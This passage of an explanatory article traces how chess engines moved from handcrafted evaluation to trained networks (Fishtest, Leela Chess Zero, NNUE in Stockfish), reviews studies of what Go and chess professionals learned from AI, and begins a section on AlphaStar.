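The next game uses 80.04 and 120.04. To save time, the team tuned 7 to 35 variables at once by randomly changing each in opposite directions for the two players. After 30,000 to 100,000 games, the new weights usually worked better than those set by hand. Kiiski put the total gain at 40 to 70 Elo points.

The developers had to guess when to stop the method. The important weights moved towards good values while the others drifted at random, and the drift eventually made the engine weaker. In the same discussion, the programmer of the engine Crafty objected to testing an engine only against itself, because it could learn to exploit its own weaknesses instead of learning to play better against others. ELF OpenGo's hidden decline later showed that the concern was reasonable.

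Fishtest, created by Gary Linscott, made such testing routine from 2013, when Stockfish 3 came out. A developer submits a change to the program, and volunteers' computers play games between the old and new versions. In *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, the developer Marco Costalba (posting as mcostalba) explained that the system also measures each computer's speed and adjusts the time limits to match.

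After each batch of results, Fishtest can update a *log-likelihood ratio*, which compares two explanations of the score:

LLR = ln(probability of these results if the change helps by a chosen amount / probability of these results if it makes no difference)

In 2013, a test ran until the log-likelihood ratio reached either +2.94, when the change passed, or −2.94, when it failed. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, the results had to fit one explanation 19 times better than the other, which limits each kind of wrong decision to about 5%. A clearly good or bad change needs fewer games than one with a tiny effect.

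One change, from 31 October 2013, revised the formula for the bonus given to pawns in a chain, presumably a diagonal line of pawns defending one another. After passing a test of 5,087 fast games, the new formula played 28,620 longer games, winning 5,042, losing 4,798 and drawing 18,780, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20131031-0513*. That is a score of 50.4%, or a gain of about 3 Elo points.

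No grandmaster could have seen such a small improvement by looking at the games. Even a 100-game match would not have revealed it, because with the same share of draws, luck typically moves the result by about 20 Elo points. But many small gains add up, and as lucasart explained in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, the developers accepted a change only if it worked at both short and long time limits.

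People still supplied the ideas. The release notes for Stockfish 12 describe the handcrafted evaluation as experts' work, tested and tuned with Fishtest. Someone had to think of rewarding pawn chains before test games could be used to set the size of the reward. Most ideas failed, at least in later years. For version 15, which already used a neural network, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200.

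This was already a form of self-play, but Stockfish's developers had to write each new version, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training produced its own.

### How long did a human partner help?

A player much weaker than an engine can still improve the engine's play by recognising positions it misjudges. In *advanced chess*, each player may consult an engine during the game. Kasparov played the first such match in 1998 and drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The engines may have reduced Kasparov's advantage in calculation, but the match does not show what either player added, because neither faced an engine playing alone.

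*Freestyle* tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with engines could matter more than the strength of the player. He may be right, but this was one tournament with few games, the teams used different computers and engines, and nobody entered the winners' computers on their own for comparison.

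In 2013, Kaufman still saw a role for human judgement. He told Quality Chess that the top engines were generally reliable in the opening but badly played some closed positions, where pawns block the centre, such as those from the French Defence. He said they were also very poor at telling won endgames from drawn ones, except when so few pieces remained that computers had solved the position.

By January 2016, even a top grandmaster playing alone was much weaker than an engine. Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number six, lost a four-game match to Komodo by 2.5 to 1.5 although he started each game with an advantage. He had an extra pawn in the first two games, a rook against a knight in the third and three free moves in the fourth, the only one he lost. ChessBase, which sells chess software, still said in an article promoting Komodo that top grandmasters had better positional judgement than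 engines. The match result does not contradict this, because Nakamura could have understood some positions better and still lost through errors in calculation.

A fair test would pit a person using an engine against the same engine alone on the same computer. If draws were as common as in the pawn-chain test, about 70 games would be enough to detect a 50-point Elo benefit with reasonable confidence, but detecting a 10-point benefit would take about 1,700. Freestyle tournaments could therefore reveal a large human contribution, but not when a small one disappeared.

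## How did trained networks replace the grandmasters' rules?

At the start of 2018, the strongest downloadable chess engines still used handcrafted evaluation functions. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish without one, but DeepMind did not release the program. Volunteers rebuilt it from the published description, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers began to replace their handcrafted rules with a neural network.

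### Leela Chess Zero

Gary Linscott, who had created Fishtest for Stockfish, announced Leela Chess Zero in January 2018. The project adapted the Go program Leela Zero to chess and followed AlphaZero's method. It relied on volunteers' computers instead of DeepMind's thousands of chips. These computers downloaded the latest network, played games with it and sent the games back for training. By June 2025, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero's 2017 chess run.

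Leela entered the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2018 and finished last in the lowest division. Its only win in 28 games came because the opposing program crashed. Ten months later, it reached the 100-game final and lost to Stockfish by one point. The table shows its first five finals against Stockfish. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists which of these Stockfish won.

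| Final ended | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | handcrafted | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| May 2019 | handcrafted | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| April 2020 | handcrafted | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| July 2020 | handcrafted | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| October 2020 | mainly a network | 54.5 | 45.5 |

These results support AlphaZero's more firmly than DeepMind's own matches could, because an independent organiser ran the competition and Stockfish's developers entered their latest version. The hardware still differed between engines. In the season that ended in April 2020, those that ran on ordinary processors had 88 cores, and those that needed graphics processors had four GPUs.

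Leela did not make handcrafted evaluation obsolete, and engines that used it kept improving. Leela's larger win, in May 2019, was by a margin equivalent to about 24 Elo points, not much more than luck can produce in 100 games. Stockfish won the title back in July 2020, still using handcrafted rules. The Stockfish team rated version 11, the last release to rely on those rules alone, 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

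### How NNUE works

Leela's network was far too slow for alpha-beta search, which has to evaluate millions of positions per second. The solution came from shogi, for which Yu Nasu designed *NNUE* in 2018. It is a small neural network that evaluates positions and needs little computation to update after each move. The letters stand for "efficiently updatable neural network", in reverse order. The shogi engine YaneuraOu used NNUE and won the 2019 computer world championship, and programmers then adapted the network for Stockfish.

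cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes the first chess version in detail. Each input combines the square of a king, a type of piece and the square where that piece stands. An example is "my king is on g1 and my knight is on b1". There are 64 squares for the king, 10 types of piece other than kings (five for each side) and 64 squares for the piece, which makes 40,960 combinations. The network actually has 41,024 inputs, because the programmers kept an unused slot for each king square from the shogi version.

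Every input has a column of 256 weights. To describe a position from the point of view of one king, the network adds up the columns for the pieces on the board:

h = b + Σ w(king's square, piece, piece's square)

Here w is a column of weights, b is a fixed list of 256 numbers, and the sum runs over all the pieces except the kings. The network repeats the calculation for the other king, which gives 512 numbers in total. Three small layers turn these into a single score for the position. The first layer holds about 10.5 million weights, and the other three together hold about 17,500.

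Suppose White's king is on g1 and a white knight moves from b1 to c3. Almost everything in the sum stays the same, so the engine only has to replace one column:

new h = old h − w(g1, knight, b1) + w(g1, knight, c3)

If the knight captures something, the engine also subtracts the captured piece's column. It makes the matching changes from Black's point of view. When a king moves, the engine must rebuild that king's sum, because every input in it includes the king's square. That takes up to 30 columns instead of two or three. A calculation that didn't skip the zero inputs would need all 41,024.

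Alpha-beta search benefits from this shortcut because it moves through the tree one move at a time, taking each move back before it tries the next. Neighbouring positions therefore share nearly all their first-layer calculation. The network also uses only whole numbers, which ordinary processors handle quickly, so it needs no GPU. Stockfish with NNUE examined about 50 million positions per second, compared with 100 million for the handcrafted version and 40,000 for Leela.

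The network's input omits some facts about the position, such as whether a king may still castle. Stockfish can omit them because its search follows the exact rules and uses the network only to evaluate the positions where it stops.

Silver and colleagues had suggested that a network's mistakes would do more harm in alpha-beta search, but NNUE worked well anyway. A likely reason is that the search goes deep enough to settle many of the tactical questions the network would get wrong.

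### Adding the network in August 2020

Stockfish's developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020 as an option beside the handcrafted evaluation. The Stockfish team had first compared the two on Fishtest:

| | One processor thread | Eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Base time per player | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Wins for NNUE | 24,193 | 12,756 |
| Draws | 27,264 | 24,567 |
| Losses | 8,543 | 2,677 |
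| Elo gain | 93 | 89 |

With so many games, luck could have changed either result by only about 2 points. NNUE won even though it examined half as many positions, so its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. In *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, Copeland put the gain over Stockfish 11 at more than 100 points, or about two years of ordinary progress.

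The gain was harder to see against other opponents. Copeland also reported a 600-game tournament on Chess.com between Leela, Stockfish with NNUE and Stockfish 11. Leela scored +3, the new Stockfish broke even and the old one scored −3, which is too close to show which engine was strongest. In the championship finals, Stockfish scored 53.5 points against Leela just before it adopted NNUE and 54.5 just after. The extra point is a poor measure of NNUE's value, because Leela had also improved between the two finals and the second had a slower time limit and more draws. But a 90-point gain over an engine's previous version doesn't guarantee the same gain against a different kind of engine.

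Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version to include the NNUE neural network. It used the network for most positions and kept the handcrafted evaluation for the rest.

### Grandmaster knowledge at second hand

The first NNUE networks for chess were trained on scores produced with the handcrafted rules they would replace. Programmers had the handcrafted version of Stockfish search millions of positions to a moderate depth and recorded the resulting scores. They then trained the networks to predict those scores without searching.

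In the earlier example, Shannon's handcrafted formula did not account for White's chance to win a knight, but a search three moves deep found it. A network trained on the search's score can learn to account for the threat to the knight without searching. AlphaGo Zero's training loop works on the same principle.

Training on search scores helps explain how the network could surpass the handcrafted evaluation that supplied its examples. It also means the grandmasters still influenced Stockfish after it first used a network. If the handcrafted evaluation gave too large a bonus for a pair of bishops, the error would affect the search scores, and the network would learn it. The search could correct the error only where the consequences appeared within a few moves.

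Human judgement reached the network as numbers, through features that experts had suggested and weights that had often been adjusted using test games. This was not demonstration data, because no human moves served as examples.

The handcrafted evaluation's influence probably faded quickly. Once Stockfish had a network, programmers could use the improved engine to score positions for training the next network. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* mentions this as a possibility, but a reader commented below the article that developers were already doing it and that the networks in the official program had all been made this way. If the reader is right, even the first official network was at least one step removed from the handcrafted scores. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the old evaluation survived each step.

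### Learning from Leela's games

Producing the scores takes far more computation than training the network, because each score requires a search with thousands of evaluations. Leela's volunteers had already done that computation for their own project, and they published their data under an open licence. On 14 June 2021, in *The importance of open data* (2021), Leela Chess Zero welcomed the first official Stockfish network trained on that data.

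The training positions and scores came from Leela's games against itself. Leela had started from random play, so the scores used to train this network did not depend on Stockfish's handcrafted rules. According to the developers' notes in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), the training needed only one GPU. The developers also wrote that they had left out a planned adjustment to the scores "because we forgot".

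The new network, trained on Leela's data, gained about 3.6 Elo points in 10,000 fast games and 2.7 in 10,000 slower ones. The margins of error were almost as large as the gains, but the network also passed the usual Fishtest check. These gains were much smaller than the 90 points from August 2020, so most of the measured improvement came from using a network at all, when its training examples still depended directly or indirectly on human rules. Data free of those rules was at least as good, but there is no sign in the test that the remaining human influence had held Stockfish back much. The comparison did not cleanly separate human from self-play knowledge, because the previous network may already have been several steps removed from the handcrafted scores.

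The training data also changed gradually. For Stockfish 14, released the following month, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. Later releases relied more on Leela. For version 18, the team could train the networks on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela.

### Removing the rules

After adding NNUE, Stockfish's developers stopped working on the handcrafted evaluation but kept it in the engine for almost three years. They hoped its calculations might become useful inputs to the network or the search, but that never happened. By 2023, Stockfish used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough score was good enough.

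On 11 July 2023, Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation. It made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code, according to their explanation, which is reproduced in chessengines' *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine was 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points weaker without it. The developers normally looked for gains of about that size, but they accepted this loss so that they could stop maintaining so much code. By then the network was doing nearly all of the evaluation, so the tests don't show how much the rules had once added to the engine's strength.

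Some users objected. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, which Soszynski started in 2023, the developer of ShashChess, an engine based on Stockfish, called the removal "a very bad idea". He accepted that the network was stronger. But the old evaluation used a few factors that players knew from strategy books. A programmer could switch some of them off to imitate a weaker player, and a student could compare them with the network's score to understand a position better.

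He was right about what Stockfish lost. The handcrafted formula could show that an isolated pawn accounted for half a point of an advantage, while the network gives only the total. Since version 15.1, the Stockfish team has also defined a total of +1 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, instead of an advantage worth one pawn. But the developers' aim was playing strength, and anyone who wanted the old evaluation could still copy it from earlier versions, as the ShashChess developer planned to do.

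Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official version without handcrafted evaluation. A second, smaller network replaced the rules in their last remaining use, evaluating positions that were easy to judge.

### Stockfish in 2026

The current release, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026 and gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18. It no longer has the small network, which sometimes evaluated positions badly. Its main network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. The developers had a strong Leela network rescore all of them, so the scores no longer came from the handcrafted evaluation.

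Stockfish has won all twelve finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship since July 2020. Leela lost ten of them, and since October 2020 Stockfish has scored between 52 and 58.5 points against it. In the latest final, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newer engine called Reckless 59 to 41.

Stockfish keeps beating Leela, the program that supplies its training scores, even though Leela's large network evaluates a single position better. That network is slow, whereas Stockfish learns to approximate its evaluations and can then examine hundreds or thousands of times as many positions. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million per second. These results don't show that alpha-beta search is better than Monte Carlo tree search in general, because the engines also differ in their networks, their hardware and how much testing people have done on them.

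Stockfish still has weaknesses. In a 2024 game, Leela defended a lost position by building a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent cannot break through. Stockfish's score stayed above +5 for more than 100 moves, even though the game was heading for a draw. Its trained network had not fully solved the endgame problem that Kaufman described in 2013. The developers say version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better.

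### What people still design

Unlike AlphaZero's network, NNUE does not suggest moves. Stockfish therefore still depends on hand-written rules to decide which moves to try first and which lines to search less deeply, and people keep improving these rules with Fishtest.

One recent addition to Stockfish's search, called correction history, adjusts the network's scores during a game. For example, if the search repeatedly shows that the network's scores are too high for a certain arrangement of pawns, Stockfish lowers the scores for similar positions. The programmer who designed the mechanism did not need to know which arrangements the network scores wrongly.

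Chess concepts have also returned to the evaluation. According to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), in November 2025 the developers gave the network *threat inputs*, which directly mark the pieces under threat. The original inputs contained this information only implicitly, in the positions of the pieces. The release notes for PlentyChess, posted in TalkChess' *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), describe the same kind of network and report that many top engines, including Reckless, have since adopted it. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

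Chess teachers would agree that threats and pawn structure matter, but with NNUE, unlike Deep Blue, nobody decides how many points a threat is worth. The programmer chooses the network's inputs, training sets the weights, and test games determine whether the change stays. Samuel divided the work in a similar way, but his checkers program was limited to the features on his list. NNUE also receives the position of every piece, so it can learn patterns that nobody has named.

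Human games still have a small part in the testing. Engines that always began from the normal starting position would play too many similar games, so Fishtest uses a large collection of opening positions. Since version 16.1, these have come entirely from the open database of Lichess, a site where people play chess online. The engines choose the moves from there, as with KataGo's outside positions.

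### Who does the work now?

Volunteers have taken over Stockfish from its original developers, according to Stockfish's *About* page. Some write the search code or design new networks. Others lend their computers to Fishtest, which has used more than 20,000 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games. Leela's volunteers supply much of the computing power that generates its training data. Linscott has worked on all three parts of this system, since he also helped start the software that trains Stockfish's networks in a few hours.

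A strong player can still suggest an idea, but the idea has to pass the same tests as anyone else's. When the Stockfish team released version 16.1, it invited chess fans to join Fishtest and programmers to work on the engine, the testing system, the network trainer and the website, but it did not ask for advice about chess.

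## What have human professionals learned from the engines?

Professional players now do much of their training with engines. The best evidence on what they have learned comes from Go, where programs went from amateur level to superhuman within about two years. Researchers can compare the moves in archived professional games from before and after that change. Tournaments forbid players to consult a program during a game, so any improvement in their moves has to come from what they learned beforehand.

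### Grading a professional's moves

Researchers grade a move by comparing an engine's estimates of the player's chance of winning after that move and after the engine's own choice. If Black has a 52% chance after the engine's choice and a 49% chance after the move actually played, the gap is 3 percentage points.

Three studies of professional Go use this method. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) grades games from 71 years, using KataGo to simulate 10,000 patterns of play for every human move, or 58 billion in total. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the years around the release of the first strong public program. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) follows Korean professionals through whole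 games.

| | 71-year study | Choi and colleagues | Korean study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games from | 1950–2021 | 2015–2019 | 2014–2020 |
| Moves graded | 5.8 million | 749,190 | 1.36 million |
| Part of the game | first 60 moves | first 30 moves | whole game |
| Grading engine | KataGo | Leela Zero | Leela Zero |

In the 71-year study, the quality of professional play changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Choi and colleagues found that the gap averaged 2.47 points per move before the public program came out and shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%, afterwards.

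That is a large change, because the losses add up over the 15 moves each player makes in the first 30. If a player lost 2.47 points per move against an opponent who always found the engine's move, the player's chance of winning would fall from about 50% to about 13%. With the smaller gap, it would fall to about 24%.

Much of the improvement came from avoiding bad moves. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it left the player's winning probability at least 10 percentage points lower than after their previous move. The number of errors fell by 34%, and the largest drop in winning probability in a game shrank by 22%.

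### Did players learn from AlphaGo's win or from the public programs?

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study its moves and DeepMind's scientific paper, but not the program, so they had to guess at the reasons for its moves. In February 2017, an update to the program Leela gave the public an engine that was stronger than any human, according to Choi and colleagues. Leela Zero followed in October 2017.

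A player can give these programs any position, including one from a game lost the day before. The program shows several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the continuation it predicts.

Professionals improved mainly after they got access to the public programs. In the Korean study, Shin and colleagues found that the gap barely narrowed from AlphaGo's win until the release of Leela Zero, but narrowed much more afterward. Choi and colleagues likewise saw no clear change in the 11 months between the match and Leela's update.

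The improvement was also gradual. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a steady trend before and after the release, they estimated a gain of only about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after Leela's update. The gain grew by 0.116 points per quarter and reached 1.3 points by the end of 2019. This is what one would expect if players needed time to adopt the programs and learn from them, but some of the later gain could be a delayed effect of studying AlphaGo's games.

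The Korean researchers used military service to test their explanation. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little or no access to Go programs. Players outside the army improved after Leela Zero came out, while those serving showed almost no improvement.

The comparison supports the idea that access mattered, but players in the army also lacked ordinary practice. They could play at most one tournament a month and had little time to study by any method. Because they played so few games, their monthly averages were also less precise, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

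Shin and colleagues concluded that people learn from an AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that players learned more because they had much more feedback. A public program gives players immediate feedback on thousands of positions they choose, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that AlphaGo happened to reach. The study can't separate the effect of this extra feedback from the effect of seeing the program's evaluations.

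More practice against a computer was not enough by itself to improve professionals' play. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals.

### Who improved most?

Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs, so they compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players younger than 27, the median age when Leela's update came out, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. The two groups had followed similar trends before the update.

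Chinese and South Korean players also improved more than Japanese players, whose country had shown much less interest in AlphaGo. An expert interviewed for the study attributed Japan's slower adoption partly to people there regarding Go as an art form. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, put the difference in improvement at 0.23 to 0.32 points.

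These comparisons probably understate the effect of the programs, because older players and Japanese players also used them. They also rely on the assumption that nothing else in those years helped young players more than older ones, or Chinese and South Korean players more than Japanese ones.

Weaker professionals gained somewhat more than stronger ones. Players in the bottom fifth reduced their gap by up to 49.3%, and those in the top tenth by up to 44.8%. Even the best players therefore had a lot to learn about the opening, which generations of professionals had studied more closely than any other part of the game.

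### Is the grading circular?

Professionals study the same engines that are used to grade their moves, or closely related ones. If Leela Zero overrates a certain corner move, a player who copies it will get better grades from Leela Zero without playing any better.

Choi and colleagues' study is the most vulnerable to this problem because Leela Zero graded the games it examined and the South Korean national team also trained with Leela Zero. The researchers rightly present the growing agreement between professionals and Leela Zero as evidence of learning from AI, but agreement cannot show that the moves were good.

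The same rise appears in the 71-year study, which used KataGo, so a quirk of Leela Zero can't explain it. The check is only partly independent, since professionals study KataGo too and both programs learned from self-play. Still, both engines are much stronger than any human, and they would have to share a large error for most of the measured improvement to be false.

The results of games between people can show, without relying on an engine, whether the players whose engine grades improved most also won more often. These results can't show that professionals improved as a group, because every game has one winner and one loser, however well they both play.

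Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since teenage professionals usually get stronger as they gain experience. After adjusting for ranking and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated that younger players' chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points.

Better opening moves, measured by the grades for the first 30 moves, explained only about 19% of the younger players' extra wins in the statistical model. The rest could come from later moves, which the grades don't cover, or from causes unrelated to the programs. The grades did predict who won, however, so they measure something that matters in games between people.

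### Memorised moves or better judgement?

A professional could improve by memorising the engine's openings without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Moves that differed from KataGo's:** about 40% of the human moves matched the engine's first choice. The team removed these, and the remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- **Later moves:** by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that appeared in no earlier game in the collection. Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, where they could hardly have memorised the whole position.
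- **Surprises:** the team looked at replies to an opponent's first departure from the engine's line. These replies also improved.

The tests rule out the simplest form of memorisation, in which both players follow an engine's game from memory until one of them forgets it. They are less effective at ruling out memorised local patterns. Go professionals have always learned joseki, the standard corner sequences, and a player might use a memorised joseki at move 30, in a whole-board position that nobody has seen before.

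The first test has a similar weakness. An engine often rates two or three moves as almost equal, so a player who remembers its second choice may play a move it rates almost as highly as its first, but the test counts that move as different. Choi and colleagues found that professionals' moves increasingly matched the engine's top three and top five choices, as well as its first.

The improvement was also concentrated early in the game, where memory helps most. In the Korean study, the gap narrowed only in each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game. Choi and colleagues estimate that the younger players gained an extra 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. Taken at face value, these averages imply an extra gain of only about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180.

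But players may have improved later in the game in ways that these grades miss, because once one side is far ahead, even a poor move hardly changes the chance of winning. Grading moves by the points they lose on the board avoids this problem. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, reports that the average loss in points also fell quickly after AlphaGo appeared.

Professionals probably learned both specific sequences and some general judgement about openings. The evidence that they became better at fighting in the middle of the game is much weaker.

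### New moves and shared openings

To measure originality, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the collection. As the collection grows, this move should come later. After 2016, it suddenly came earlier, which means professionals were leaving the old openings sooner.

Some of these moves may have been new only to people, because players could have found them in private practice with an engine. To check for this, the team added 600,000 moves from engine games to the collection, dated just before superhuman programs arrived, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

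New moves also became much better. The table uses numbers calculated from the study's estimates to show the average quality of moves, in percentage points, compared with ordinary moves before superhuman programs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| The first new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, leaving the known sequences usually cost a professional something. Afterwards, new moves were almost as good as ordinary ones.

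The paper's title suggests that AI improved decisions by increasing novelty, but these numbers give that idea only limited support. New moves were still slightly worse than other moves, so playing more of them would not by itself raise the average. Only one move per game counts as new, so the extra improvement in new moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. The later moves in a new line could matter more, but they count as ordinary in the table. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

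Professionals who abandon the old openings can still end up playing much the same new ones as each other. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that linked AI to a narrower range of patterns, and a study that found professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then settled down.

Their own study measures how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They place an extra stone at a random empty point, use KataGo to predict how this affects the ownership of each group and open area, and repeat this many times. When the ownership of many groups and areas changes together, the position has high "tension", and a player can't deal with one fight without considering the others.

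Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then levelled off above its earlier level. In Cerioli and colleagues' data, stronger amateurs play games with less tension than weaker ones, so greater skill alone does not explain the rise among professionals. The rise brought professional games closer to those of the engines.

This complicates the view that nothing changed until AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began at about the time of early Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone. The timing is weak evidence that those programs caused it, since they played far worse than professionals, and fashions in human play also change on their own. The 71-year study measured the quality of moves, not the complexity of positions, so both findings can be right. Professionals may have begun to play more complicated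 games years before they began to play better openings.

More complicated positions could also hide professionals' progress in the middle game. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human errors become more frequent as fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates appear to stay low. If professionals now reach harder positions and make no more mistakes than before, they may have become more skilful even though the gap between them and the engines has not narrowed.

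### Training with chess computers

Chess players could practise with computers decades before the machines became stronger than the best humans. *Training with AI*, by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), uses the fact that these computers reached some countries later than others. Players in Western Europe could buy them from 1977, but Soviet players had to wait until 1989.

Gaessler and Piezunka's study covers about 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000, according to a summary by Choi and colleagues. The computers helped players improve, but only those who were weaker than the machines. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that the computers helped because human training partners were scarce. A player in a small town might have had nobody suitable to play against, but a computer was always available.

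The early machines taught players little because they showed only the move they played, without alternatives or chances of winning. The finding that they helped only weaker players is consistent with Crazy Stone's lack of effect on Go professionals, who already had strong colleagues to practise with. Later programs could teach the best players because they were stronger and could evaluate every alternative.

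### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

A player cannot see the general ideas behind an engine's moves just by studying them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network represents each chess position with long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in these numbers that distinguished the lines AlphaZero chose from the alternatives its search rejected. They treated each direction as a possible concept, and kept it only if another network could learn it from examples and it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

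The team then selected positions that illustrated each concept. No one put the concepts into words for the players. Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2,700 and 2,800 and one between 2,600 and 2,700, went through three stages:

1. They solved four positions for each of three or four concepts.
2. They saw AlphaZero's preferred move and its main calculations for the same positions.
3. They solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

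| Grandmaster | Positions per test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters did better in the second test. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth grandmaster got only one more position right.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking a Black pawn to advance, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and in one variation this allowed White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and keep the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions at first, and two of four afterwards.

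Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a different concept before the lesson but missed its move in a new position afterwards. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong.

The experiment suggests that top players can learn from such examples, but it is too small to establish how much. The second test used different positions, which may have been easier. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this type of problem. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so after seeing a dozen of its solutions, a grandmaster might have become better at guessing its moves without becoming better at chess. A stronger test would measure whether the players got better results in their own games.

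Computer advice may also make chess more uniform among ordinary players. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) compared players on an online platform and found that those who had used more AI feedback played a less varied set of openings as a group. The feedback may not be the cause, because players who ask for a lot of analysis may already prefer well-known openings. The study also looked at how openings changed on the days when the platform altered its feedback feature, which better separates the two explanations. The findings may not apply to professionals, who have a reason to avoid openings their opponents expect.

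### What changed in professional life?

The clearest change is in how professionals prepare. Go players used to learn from books and old games, and discuss the moves with each other after a match. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that these discussions had become "almost meaningless" once players could look up the winning probability of each move. He had used a program since 2017, partly to predict his opponents' opening moves.

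Shogi went through a similar change. *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (2022) divides professional shogi between 1968 and 2019 into three periods. In the first, players studied books and famous old games, and strategies developed slowly. In the second, information technology allowed new strategies to spread faster. The third began in 2013, when a program first defeated a professional. The paper quotes Watanabe's view that the skill gap between players narrows when everyone can use AI.

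The Go evidence supports that view only in part. The programs narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger professionals but widened the gap between younger and older ones. A private teacher or a strong study group matters less when anyone can get expert analysis from free software, and a young player who learns to use that software well can catch up sooner. Older professionals therefore lose more games to younger opponents, which can reduce their prize money.

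Four years after AlphaGo's victory, sponsors were still paying large sums to see people play Go, and top players could earn a very good living, even though computers were far stronger. Choi and colleagues report that Shin Jin-seo won $920,754 in prize money in 2020, and that Iyama Yuta of Japan won $1,179,456. The Nongshim Cup, a team competition between China, Japan and South Korea, paid $450,000 to the winning team. These figures cover only a few stars and famous events, and without comparable figures from before 2016, they can't show whether AI raised or lowered professional incomes.

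Shin and colleagues quote Lee Sedol as saying after the 2016 match that AlphaGo had made him realise "that I must study Go more". But he retired in 2019 and gave the strength of AI as one of his reasons.

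## Why did StarCraft and other complex games still need human data?

In 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind again used human games in training, this time for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of people playing, then improved by playing against versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this design to that of the first AlphaGo. A version of AlphaStar trained without the recordings was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent.

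In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct bases and build armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Both players act at the same time, and each can see the opponent's activity only within sight of their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. At each step AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices, because it had to pick a type of action, which of its units would carry it out, a target, and when to act next.

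### The exploration problem

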